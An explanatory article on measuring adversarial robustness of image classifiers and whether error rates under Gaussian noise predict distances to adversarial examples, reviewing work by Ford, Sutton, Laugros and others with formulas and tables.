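# Measuring adversarial robustness at scale, and how it relates to robustness to noise

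## What adversarial robustness and noise robustness are

Adversarial robustness and noise robustness are two measures of how reliably a machine-learning classifier stays correct when its input changes slightly. In the adversarial case, an attacker looks for any small change that makes the classifier wrong. In the noise case, every input value shifts by a random amount that doesn't depend on the classifier. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Adversarial failures became a separate field of study after Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify a picture it had previously got right.

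Robustness to noise is simple to measure by adding noise to inputs, running the classifier and counting its mistakes. Measuring adversarial robustness is much harder because it requires finding the worst small change to each input, and for a large network nobody can usually be sure of having found it. It would therefore be very convenient if we could learn something about adversarial robustness from noise tests, but researchers disagree on whether we can.

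### Images as points, and the distance between them

A classifier receives an image as a list of n numbers, each between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so n = 3,072. Images from ImageNet, a much larger collection, usually enter the classifier at 224 by 224 pixels, so n = 150,528. The classifier maps these n numbers to a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Every possible image is a point in n-dimensional space, and altering an image moves its point.

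Most papers measure the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. In high dimensions they give very different numbers. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255, produces a change with an l∞ size of 0.03 but an l2 size of 1.74. The same shift on an ImageNet image has an l2 size of about 12. So a perturbation budget ε, the largest change an attacker may make, means little without a stated norm.

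The budget must also be small enough that the right answer stays the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed to earlier work that claimed 70% accuracy at an l∞ budget of 0.7. An attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, so that no classifier can tell what it showed.

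### The error set

A single object is enough to define both kinds of robustness. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, call it the error set E: all the points in input space that the classifier gets wrong, on the assumption that an altered image keeps the label of the original. Then:

- noise robustness = P[x + z ∉ E], the probability that a noisy image lies outside E
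- adversarial robustness = P[d(x, E) > ε], the probability that a clean image lies further than ε from E

Here x is a clean image drawn at random, z is a list of n independent Gaussian random numbers with standard deviation σ, and d(x, E) is the distance from x to the nearest point of E. In the second formula, only the choice of image is random. For a given image, the error rate in noise is μ, the probability that x + z falls inside E. Some researchers report the distance d(x, E) itself instead of the share of images for which it exceeds a fixed ε. If blur, fog or compression replaces the noise, the first formula gives corruption robustness, which test sets such as ImageNet-C measure.

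Noise robustness depends on how much volume E has where the noise tends to fall, while adversarial robustness depends only on how close the nearest point of E is.

A two-dimensional example is enough to show the difference. The "image" has two values and lies at the point (0, 0), the noise has σ = 0.5, and two classifiers both classify the clean image correctly.

| Classifier | Where it is wrong | Distance to nearest error (l2) | Error rate in noise, μ |
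|---|---|---|---|
| A | everywhere to the right of the line x₁ = 1 | 1.00 | 2.3% |
| B | only in a disc of radius 0.05 around (0.35, 0) | 0.30 | 0.4% |

B makes about a sixth as many mistakes in noise as A, but its nearest error is less than a third as far away. With a budget of ε = 0.5, A is adversarially robust at this point and B is not.

The definitions allow a real network to behave like B. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks* (Rossolini, 2026) illustrates a similar case, in which the errors near an image occupy only a small, narrow region, and also tests how often random search finds errors in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. An image counted as a failure if even one of up to 700,000 random perturbations of a given size made the network misclassify it. Attacks of the same size still made far more images fail, and the gap closed only when the perturbations were large. Nearby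 errors must therefore lie in very few of the possible directions. They could be isolated specks like B's, but an error set like A's could produce the same result, because in thousands of dimensions even a flat boundary quite close to the image cuts off only a small share of the directions.

### Searching for the nearest errors

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier becomes more wrong about the true class, and the gradient of L, which measures how a small change to each input value affects the loss. For an l∞ budget, PGD works as follows.

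1. Start from a random point within ε of the clean image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to all n input values.
3. Move every value by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, put it back at the limit (this is the projection). Return to step 2.

Each round replaces x′ with Π(x′ + α · sign(∇L)), where Π is the projection and α is the step size. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255.

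Their results were the first of their kind and have long since been surpassed, but they show how measured accuracy depends on the attack. One network, which they had trained to resist PGD, classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Only the effort of the search differed between these attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right after a stated attack with a stated budget. It is therefore an upper bound on the true value, because a better search can only lower it.

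Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. This is decent evidence that the bound is fairly tight for the networks they examined. It carries over poorly to networks with gradient masking, where the gradients are useless to an attacker and PGD fails even though adversarial examples exist. Partly for this reason, many evaluators now run a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack.

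### Training for each kind of robustness

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here δ is the alteration, y is the true class, and the E before the bracket is an average over training images, not the error set. The trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current network, and then takes a normal training step on the altered images. With seven PGD steps, every training step needs about eight gradient computations instead of one. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained this way gave the same class for every image, although the same networks learned well from clean images.

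Noise augmentation is far simpler and adds almost no computation, since it involves no search. Ford and colleagues drew a noise level at random for each image, between zero and a chosen maximum, added Gaussian noise at that level, and trained as usual. Noise can still cause errors after this training. A CIFAR-10 network that they trained with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

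### What measuring at scale requires

A useful metric has to work on thousands of test images and on large models, without too much computation per image. Noise accuracy over a whole test set easily satisfies these requirements. Testing one noisy copy of each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images takes 10,000 runs of the network, and the standard error is at most half a percentage point, regardless of n or the size of the network. Twenty steps of PGD on the same images take 200,000 gradient computations.

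Noise sampling's compute advantage over attacks shrinks or reverses when μ is estimated for each image separately. Testing a thousand noisy copies of an image takes more compute than a short attack, and measuring an error rate of one in a million takes millions of samples. Noise sampling still has a known margin of error, while an attack that finds nothing does not, because nobody knows how much a stronger attack would have found.

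Scores must also be comparable across models, so every model must be tested with the same norm, budget and attack, or the same noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) complain in *PRBench* that researchers who train networks for probabilistic robustness (the probability that a prediction stays correct under perturbations from a stated distribution) each chose their own metrics. *PRBench* instead evaluates 229 models, trained on seven datasets, with one protocol.

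### Why nobody simply computes the distance

We can calculate d(x, E) exactly for small networks. Most of the theory concerns networks built from ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function and searching for an error is easy. But k units can have up to 2^k combinations of on and off, and the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked in *Reluplex* had 300 units, with only five inputs. Their algorithm avoids most of the cases in practice, but they also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Their proof turns any instance of 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a given logical formula, into a question about a ReLU network. A method that was fast on every network would therefore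 be fast on 3-SAT and every other problem in NP.

Even an approximate answer is hard to compute. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the size of the smallest adversarial change to within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons. Their proof covers the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that approximating a ReLU network's largest output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, even for two-layer networks.

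Aaronson (2026) reported on his blog in October that an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT requires exponential time. The refutation removes the support for a further running-time bound that Weng and colleagues had derived from the hypothesis. The hardness results above assume only that P differs from NP, which is still an open question.

These theorems concern worst-case networks, and the networks people actually train might be easier to verify. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that some networks stay hard to verify exactly after small random changes to every weight, so the hardness does not always depend on finely tuned weights. The result relies on a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, and Soltanalian notes that it does not imply that typical trained networks are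 hard to verify.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with six convolutional networks for small images, all trained to make their robustness provable. The verifier was α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. Of 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, using about 35 days of computing without producing an answer. On the worst of the six networks, 14% of checks timed out. The competition's ImageNet benchmark has only 18 checks, all on a single network with 138 million parameters. Exact verification is therefore practical for small networks but far from a routine way to measure the robustness of large ones.

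Researchers can instead bound the distance from above and below. An attack that finds an error at some distance proves that d(x, E) is no larger than that distance. A certificate, which is a proof that no error exists within some radius, shows that d(x, E) is at least that radius. Weng and colleagues' certified radii came within a factor of two to three of the exact distance on small networks and took less than a ten-thousandth of the computing time. Ford and colleagues proposed also measuring errors in noise and other corruptions, partly because computing exact adversarial robustness means solving an NP-hard problem for every test image.

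Researchers hold four main views on what to measure. Some think adversarial failures and failures in noise have one cause, so the error rate in noise measures both. Others treat them as separate problems that need separate tests. A third group accepts only a search for the worst case, and a fourth would measure the probability of failure itself. They disagree on four questions: whether the error rate in noise predicts the distance to the nearest adversarial example, whether training against one kind of perturbation protects against the other, whether the two measures rank models the same way as models and data grow, and whether a score that takes less compute can replace the attack search.

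## The view that both failures have one cause, and noise error measures both

The idea that adversarial examples and mistakes in noise are the same failure comes from Ford and colleagues. Many researchers had found it strange that an accurate network could have an error so close to almost every image, and they looked for a flaw in the networks to explain it. Ford and colleagues asked how close the nearest error should be, given how often the same network gets noisy copies of the image wrong, and concluded that it should be about as close as the errors that attacks find. If they are right, adversarial examples need no separate explanation, and an error rate in noise also measures adversarial robustness.

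### From an error rate to a distance

The argument starts with the half-space model, which describes the simplest error set. In this model, the boundary between right and wrong answers near a clean image x is a flat plane, and the classifier is wrong everywhere beyond it. The model holds exactly for a linear classifier with two classes, which takes a fixed weighted sum of the input values and chooses a class by whether the sum passes a threshold.

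Let d be the distance from x to the plane, and let w be the unit vector pointing from x toward the nearest point on the plane.

1. The classifier gets the noisy image x + z wrong exactly when the noise carries it a distance of at least d in the direction w, so when w·z ≥ d.
2. The number w·z is the sum w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is itself Gaussian. Its mean is 0 and its variance is σ²(w₁² + … + wₙ²), which is just σ² because w has length 1.
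3. The error rate is therefore μ = P[w·z ≥ d] = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t.
4. Solving for d gives the half-space formula:

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative when μ is below one half, so the distance comes out positive.

Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier that has a 1% error rate in Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, its nearest error is 0.23 away. That distance is tiny for a CIFAR-10 image, because spreading it evenly over all 3,072 values changes each by about one brightness level out of 255.

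Lowering the error rate increases this distance very slowly:

| Error rate μ at σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error (l2) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| one in a million | 0.48 |
| one in a billion | 0.60 |

Cutting the error rate in noise from 1% to one in a billion makes the nearest error only 2.6 times as far away. Ford and colleagues point out that in very heavy noise, with σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. People can hardly see a change of size 5 on ImageNet. So if the half-space model is right, a classifier that resists every change too small to see must make practically no mistakes in heavy noise.

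### Why the gap grows with the number of pixels

The number of input values, n, determines how large the noise is, although it doesn't appear in the formula. The squared length of z is a sum of n squares that average σ² each, so a typical noisy image lies σ√n from the clean one. With σ = 0.1 and three input values, this distance is 0.17, less than the 0.23 to the nearest error. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, 24 times as far as the nearest error. A typical noisy ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels is 38.8 away, 167 times as far as the nearest error.

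The noise has to be so much larger because nearly all of it runs parallel to the plane. Only its component along w brings the image closer to the plane, and that component has a typical size of σ however many pixels there are. An attacker puts the whole change along w. The ratio of the noise's typical size to the distance to the nearest error is √n / −Φ⁻¹(μ), or √n / 2.33 at an error rate of 1%.

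In high dimensions, almost all noisy images lie close to the surface of a sphere of radius σ√n around the clean image, and μ is roughly the share of that surface that the plane cuts off. Most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is very near its equator, so a plane that cuts off even 1% of it must pass close to the centre.

Before Ford and colleagues' paper, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) had already proved the square root of n relationship for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. They considered noise of a fixed length in a random direction, and how long it could be before it changed more than a share μ of the answers. For μ below 1/12, they showed that this length is between √n / √(2 ln(2/μ)) and √n / √(1 − 12μ) times the distance to the boundary. At μ = 1%, the two limits are 0.31√n and 1.07√n, and the half-space formula gives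 0.43√n, which lies between them.

They also measured the gap on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. A linear classifier that separated fours from fives had an average adversarial distance of 0.08, and its error rate was 1% under random noise of length 0.97. The ratio of these lengths is 12, which matches the formula's value for 784 pixels. A quadratic and a cubic classifier, whose boundaries are curved, had ratios of 11 and 10.

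Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the theorem to classifiers whose boundaries are slightly curved. If an attacker can search only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space, their theory predicts that the smallest successful change is about √(n/m) times the smallest change overall. This covers cases from a single random direction (m = 1) to an ordinary attack (m = n). They tested the prediction on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. For subspaces as small as a hundredth of the full dimension, the average measured distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. This is good evidence that the boundaries are fairly flat. It is only indirect evidence about random noise, because a hundredth of an ImageNet image's dimensions is still about 1,500, far more than the single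 direction of random noise.

### How well the formula fits trained networks

Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula on five networks. Three were CIFAR-10 networks, trained ordinarily, with noise augmentation, and adversarially. The other two were ImageNet networks, trained ordinarily and with noise augmentation. For each test image, they estimated the noise level σ at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong. They also ran PGD from the clean image and recorded the distance to the nearest error it found. If the half-space model holds, that distance should be 2.33σ.

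The medians for most groups of 50 images lay close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated from it the most, with errors further away than the formula predicts.

The test has some weaknesses. The medians don't show how far individual images fall from the line. PGD could move an image by at most 1, so no recorded distance exceeds 1. The formula gives a distance of 1 at σ = 0.43, so the test could not confirm the prediction for images that withstand more noise than that. PGD may also miss the nearest error, so the true distances could be shorter than the plotted ones.

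Ford and colleagues also drew two cases in detail. In each, they chose a wrong class that the network sometimes gave to noisy copies of the image, then used PGD to search for an input that the network would misclassify as that same class.

| | CIFAR-10 image | ImageNet image (a panda) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise level σ | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Typical size of the noise | 2.22 | 31.4 |
| Noisy copies in the chosen wrong class | 0.21% (frog) | 0.1% (miniature poodle) |
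| Predicted distance to an error | 0.081 | 0.246 |
| Distance at which PGD found one | 0.159 | 0.189 |

The prediction is about half the measured distance in the first case and 30% too large in the second. Both predictions are quite close, considering that the noise is 14 times as large as the adversarial change in one case and 166 times as large in the other. One of the CIFAR-10 figures is probably a misprint, because an error rate of 0.21% gives a distance of 0.115, and a distance of 0.081 corresponds to an error rate of 2.1%. If the error rate is correct, the formula is more accurate than it appears from the table.

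The formula does less well on the panda when the attack can choose any wrong class. Ford and colleagues found an error at a distance of 0.024, a tenth of the prediction. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the 0.1% error rate counts only the noisy copies that the network called poodles. But for the formula to predict 0.024, the network would have to get 38% of all noisy copies wrong. Overestimating the distance is worse than underestimating it for anyone who wants to use noise as a safety test, because it makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

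To see the shape of the error set, they drew two-dimensional slices of image space through a clean image, an error from noise and an error from PGD. In both cases above, the two errors lay in one connected region with a nearly straight edge. In some other slices, however, the two errors belonged to different wrong classes.

Another CIFAR-10 example is perhaps more persuasive than the pictures. The network misclassified about 1.7% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.05, for which the formula gives a distance of 0.106, and PGD found an error at 0.12. Ford and colleagues averaged many of the misclassified copies. The network misclassified the average too, although it was only 0.33 from the clean image. This is what would happen if the errors filled a half-space, because the average of points on one side of a plane is on the same side. If the errors were in small, isolated regions scattered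 around the image, their average would most likely fall between those regions, where the network is correct.

Recent measurements are also evidence against isolated specks, but they don't fit a single flat plane either. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, 2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 images and looked for up to 50 directions from each, all at right angles to one another, in which the boundary was as close as possible. The distance grew only slowly from one direction to the next, and the boundary mostly stayed close in the directions between them. If the boundary were a single plane, no direction at right angles to the shortest path would reach it. Nine planes, one for each wrong class, could account for only nine such directions, so the boundary must bend around the image to some extent.

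### A bound that holds for every classifier

The half-space formula depends on the shape of the error set. Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that doesn't, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which mathematicians proved in the 1970s. For any error set E with error rate μ in the noise around x, and every distance ε ≥ 0,

P[d(x + z, E) ≤ ε] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

The left side is the share of noisy images that lie within ε of an error. The two sides are equal when E is a half-space. The right side reaches one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), so at least half of all noisy images lie within that distance of an error. The same expression appears in the half-space formula, but here it is an upper limit on the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error.

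Even if a classifier gets 99% of noisy images right at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% are within 0.47.

The theorem needs no assumption about the model because it holds for every set whose probability under Gaussian noise we can define, and a network affects the result only through its error set. It resembles the older fact that a circle is the shortest fence around a field of a given area. Among all sets that contain 1% of the noisy images, a half-space has the fewest noisy images close to it. Breaking the half-space into specks adds edge, which puts more noisy images near an error. So rearranging the errors can't protect noisy images beyond this limit, and the only way to raise the limit at a given noise level is to make fewer errors.

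However, the inequality bounds the distance to the nearest error from a typical noisy image, not from the clean one. The theorem allows a classifier that is right about every point within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong about every point further out, though no real network looks like this. With noise of σ = 0.1, this classifier would get about 1% of noisy copies of the image wrong. A typical noisy copy would be less than 0.2 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image would be 5.71 away from one. Any conclusion about clean images therefore still depends on the boundary being roughly flat.

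Ford and colleagues compared their five networks with this limit. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy and took the median distance to an error. For all five networks, the medians were close to the largest value that the theorem permits. Given how often these networks failed in noise, no other arrangement of their errors could have put the typical noisy image much farther from an error. PGD can overstate the distances, so the networks may be farther from the limit than they seem.

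Earlier theorems of this kind concerned artificial data. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but an attack restricted to the spheres found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, which has radius 1. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues also proved that in n dimensions, for any classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to an error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) groups the work of Ford and colleagues with these results because they all use some form of Gaussian isoperimetry.

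These theorems depend on how the data are distributed, which nobody knows for photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked the usual assumption that each class spreads smoothly over image space. They found that real classes occupy such a small part of that space that the theoretical bound becomes meaningless. In practice, attacks did get easier with resolution. Between 64 and 400 pixels per side, the mean squared change per value needed for an attack fell by a factor of about 6 on one dataset and more than 20 on another. The total l2 size of the change still grew, because the number of values rose 39-fold.

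Ford and colleagues avoid this difficulty by applying the theorem to the noise around a single photograph. Whoever runs the test generates the noise, and so knows its distribution exactly.

### The case for reporting errors in noise

Ford and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who proposes a defence report its test error in noise, which they call a "computationally tractable evaluation metric". They want it reported alongside the results of attacks and tests on other kinds of image corruption.

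For a single image, the half-space formula converts the measured error rate into a predicted distance. This distance grows slowly as the error rate falls, so sampling error in the rate has little effect on it. If the true error rate is 1%, a sample of 1,000 noisy copies typically gives a predicted distance within about 5% of the value for the true rate.

Reporting accuracy at a fixed σ is simpler for a whole test set, but that average can't be used directly in the formula. An average error rate of 1% could mean that the classifier fails 1% of the time on every image, or that it always fails on one image in a hundred and never on the rest. Ford and colleagues checked how the errors were spread for a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested at σ = 0.1. About 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. If the half-space model holds, each of those images has an error within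 a distance of 0.31.

Ford and colleagues' other main argument is that a good score in noise is hard to fake. They counted hundreds of papers on defences published since 2013, but knew of only one, by Mądry and colleagues, whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed. Many defences had merely masked their gradients, which defeats PGD but doesn't change how many mistakes a network makes in noise. The failed defences that Ford and colleagues examined did no better in noise than undefended networks.

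Used alone, the noise test can also reject a defence that improves adversarial robustness. Ford and colleagues found one adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small attacks but did worse in noise than an ordinary network. They attributed this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

Their last argument is that a model that still fails in average conditions can't be secure in the worst case. If a classifier makes mistakes on randomly altered images, an attacker can use those mistakes and doesn't need to search for the smallest possible change.

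## The view that the two are separate and need separate tests

Ford and colleagues infer the errors near a clean image from a network's mistakes in noise. Other researchers think we can learn little about attacks this way, because a network can withstand very large random changes to an image and still have an error close by. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) make the strongest case for this view in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They proved that random sampling can have almost no chance of finding a nearby error, and measured the effect on networks for four image collections.

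### Why random noise misses a nearby boundary

Their first theorem assumes a flat boundary, as the half-space model does, but limits the total size of the noise. Each noisy copy is a random point in a ball of radius r around the clean image, and the boundary passes at a smaller distance d. The share of noisy copies that land on the wrong side is then at most

μ ≤ ½ (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

A short geometric argument gives this limit.

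1. The noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong fill a cap, which is the part of the ball that the plane cuts off.
2. The flat base of the cap has radius √(r² − d²), and the whole cap fits inside half a ball of that radius.
3. In n dimensions, volume grows with the nth power of the radius. The half-ball therefore takes up ½(√(r² − d²)/r)ⁿ of the original ball, which is the limit above.

Let δ = r/d be the size of the noise as a multiple of the distance to the boundary. The limit becomes ½(1 − 1/δ²)^(n/2). With n = 3 input values and δ = 5, up to 47% of noisy copies could be wrong. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and the same δ, the limit is about 3 in 10²⁸. Testing a billion noisy copies a second would take at least 100 billion years, on average, to find the first mistake. Even at δ = 10, at most one noisy copy in ten million is wrong.

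The theorem doesn't contradict Ford and colleagues' formula, because the total size of the noise stays fixed as n grows in the theorem but grows with √n in the formula.

One image near a plane proves little about a whole classifier, so Sutton and colleagues also built a model of the data in which a classifier is accurate, easy to attack and stable in noise all at once. Each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1, and the boundary is the plane halfway between the two centres. Suppose that each centre is only 0.05 from this plane, so that the balls overlap almost completely. In two dimensions the classifier would be nearly useless, with an error rate of 47%. But most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies very close to the plane through its centre, so in 10,000 dimensions almost every point is on the correct side, about 0.05 from the boundary. Their theorems then give the following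 limits:

- the classifier gets fewer than two clean points in a million wrong
- all but about two points in a million have an error within a distance of 0.1
- random noise of size 0.5 causes a mistake less than 0.4% of the time

They proved similar results for boundaries that curve, as long as the curve isn't too steep.

The effect depends on the margin, which is the distance from a typical point to the boundary, here 0.05. Noise of size r in n dimensions pushes a point toward the boundary by only about r/√n, which shrinks as n grows while the margin stays the same.

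Sutton and colleagues confirmed the role of the margin by removing it. In their second model, each class fills one half of the same ball, and the boundary is the plane where the halves meet. The classifier still makes no mistakes on clean data, but most points are now only about 1/√n from the boundary, so their distance shrinks as fast as the push from the noise. With noise as large as the ball, the probability of a mistake stays at 12% or more however large n becomes. Any fixed gap between the halves makes the probability fall exponentially again. Random sampling therefore reveals the weakness easily when the data reach the boundary, but even a small margin hides it.

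### How trained networks behave in large noise

To see whether real networks have the same weakness, Sutton and colleagues trained small networks to tell apart pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a collection of German traffic signs. They also tested two existing ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, on 20,480 images.

For each image that a network classified correctly, they computed the gradient of the loss once and moved the image in that direction. They tried 256 step lengths, up to an l2 size of 5, and kept the shortest one that changed the network's answer. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was δ times this length. An image counted as failing in noise if any of the 2,000 changed the answer.

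| Test images | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to attack | 89.96% | 53.01% | 77.00% | 94.2% | 97.07% |
| Of those, fail in noise at δ = 2 | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | almost none | almost none |
| at δ = 5 | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% | almost none | almost none |
| at δ = 10 | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

The figures for the first three collections are medians over several pairs of classes. On CIFAR-10, about nine images in ten were open to attack, but noise twice as large as the attack changed the answer for only about one in 600 of those. Noise hardly affected the ImageNet networks, even at five times the size of the attack. This fits the theory, because ImageNet images have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images.

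In one of the examples, an attack of l2 size 0.39, which changed no pixel value by more than 0.05, made the network classify a CIFAR-10 picture of an aeroplane as a cat. Of 2,000 random perturbations ten times as large, only four did the same. This image counts as a failure at δ = 10, although the network classified 99.8% of its noisy copies correctly. Average accuracy in noise was therefore much higher than one might infer from the last row of the table.

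The results also varied widely around the medians. At δ = 10, the share of CIFAR-10 images that failed ranged from 6.4% for deer against dogs to 45% for ships against trucks.

The networks still failed in noise far more often than the flat-boundary theorem allows. If at most one noisy copy in ten million is wrong, testing 2,000 copies of each image should reveal a mistake for no more than about one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000 at δ = 10. Sutton and colleagues found mistakes for two images in five. The main reason is probably that their attack searches along a single direction, so it can easily miss the nearest error and overstate the distance. For a few images, noise no larger than the attack changed the answer, which proves that there was a nearer error. The boundary may also bend toward the image. A stronger attack would succeed with smaller changes, so the true gap between attacks and noise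 is probably wider than the table suggests.

Sutton and colleagues also tried noise augmentation on CIFAR-10. With random changes of up to ±1 in every pixel value, median test accuracy fell from 95.8% to 84.0%, and the share of correctly classified images that were vulnerable to attack rose from 90% to 97%. This noise is extreme, but changes of up to ±0.1 didn't reduce the vulnerable share either.

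They conclude that adding noise is an inefficient way to detect or remove adversarial examples. Their evidence is very strong for noise only a few times larger than the attack.

### Training for one kind and testing on the other

Even if random sampling can't find adversarial examples, the two kinds of robustness might still be correlated. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, tested this by training networks for one kind and measuring the other. They concluded that the two are independent.

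Their measure is a robustness score, the accuracy on altered images divided by the accuracy on clean ones:

R = A(altered) / A(clean)

A network that gets 80% of clean images and 60% of blurred images right has a score of 0.75 for blur.

They started with 17 kinds of everyday image damage and used two tests to shorten the list. They dropped any perturbation that barely affected an ordinary network, such as JPEG compression, for which the score was above 0.97. When training on one perturbation also protected against another, they kept only one of them. For example, a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 0.99 on Gaussian noise, so they kept only Gaussian noise. For the same reason, they kept only one of four kinds of blur. Ten perturbations remained, including contrast loss, colour shifts, rotation and covering part of the image.

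The networks were all ResNet-18s, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and sorted ImageNet pictures into five broad classes: birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. One had ordinary training, one trained on all ten perturbations, and four trained on adversarial examples, each from a different attack. The attacks were PGD, its single-step version FGSM, and two variants that push the image toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The maximum change to each pixel value ranged from 1 to 13 brightness levels out of 255. Laugros and colleagues repeated the experiments with ResNet-50 and reached the same conclusions.

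Training on everyday damage gave no protection against attacks. It raised the mean score on the ten perturbations from 0.85 to 0.97, but the score against PGD only went from 0.00 to 0.01. PGD scores could miss a small improvement, because an attack this strong would still succeed if the nearest error had moved slightly further away. Laugros and colleagues also used weaker attacks, computed on a different network and then transferred. There was no sign of improvement there either, as the ordinary network scored 0.68 against transferred FGSM and the network trained on everyday damage scored 0.67.

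The results in the other direction are much less clear:

| Perturbation | Ordinary network | Four adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.91 to 0.96 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.91 to 0.94 |
| Periodic interference | 0.81 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Covered area | 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.95 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.78 to 0.79 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.86 to 0.88 |
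| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 to 0.83 |
| Colour shift | 0.72 | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| Contrast loss | 0.87 | 0.73 to 0.78 |
| **Mean** | 0.85 | 0.84 to 0.85 |

Laugros and colleagues base their conclusion on the means, which are almost equal because large effects in the separate rows cancel out. All four adversarially trained networks did much better with Gaussian noise and blur but worse with contrast loss, colour shifts and translation. If the two properties were independent, adversarial training would leave each of these scores roughly unchanged.

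The mean also depends on which perturbations Laugros and colleagues kept. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur. If their average counted Gaussian noise three times and blur four times to match, the PGD-trained network would score 0.88 and the ordinary one 0.83. Dropping overlapping perturbations is reasonable, but this weighting is also reasonable and would have shown a benefit from PGD training.

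"Independent" is therefore too strong. The tables support the narrower conclusion that training on everyday damage didn't protect these networks against attacks, while training on attacks made them more robust to some kinds of everyday damage and less robust to others. Training on attacks helped with noise in particular, so the two properties are clearly related in that direction.

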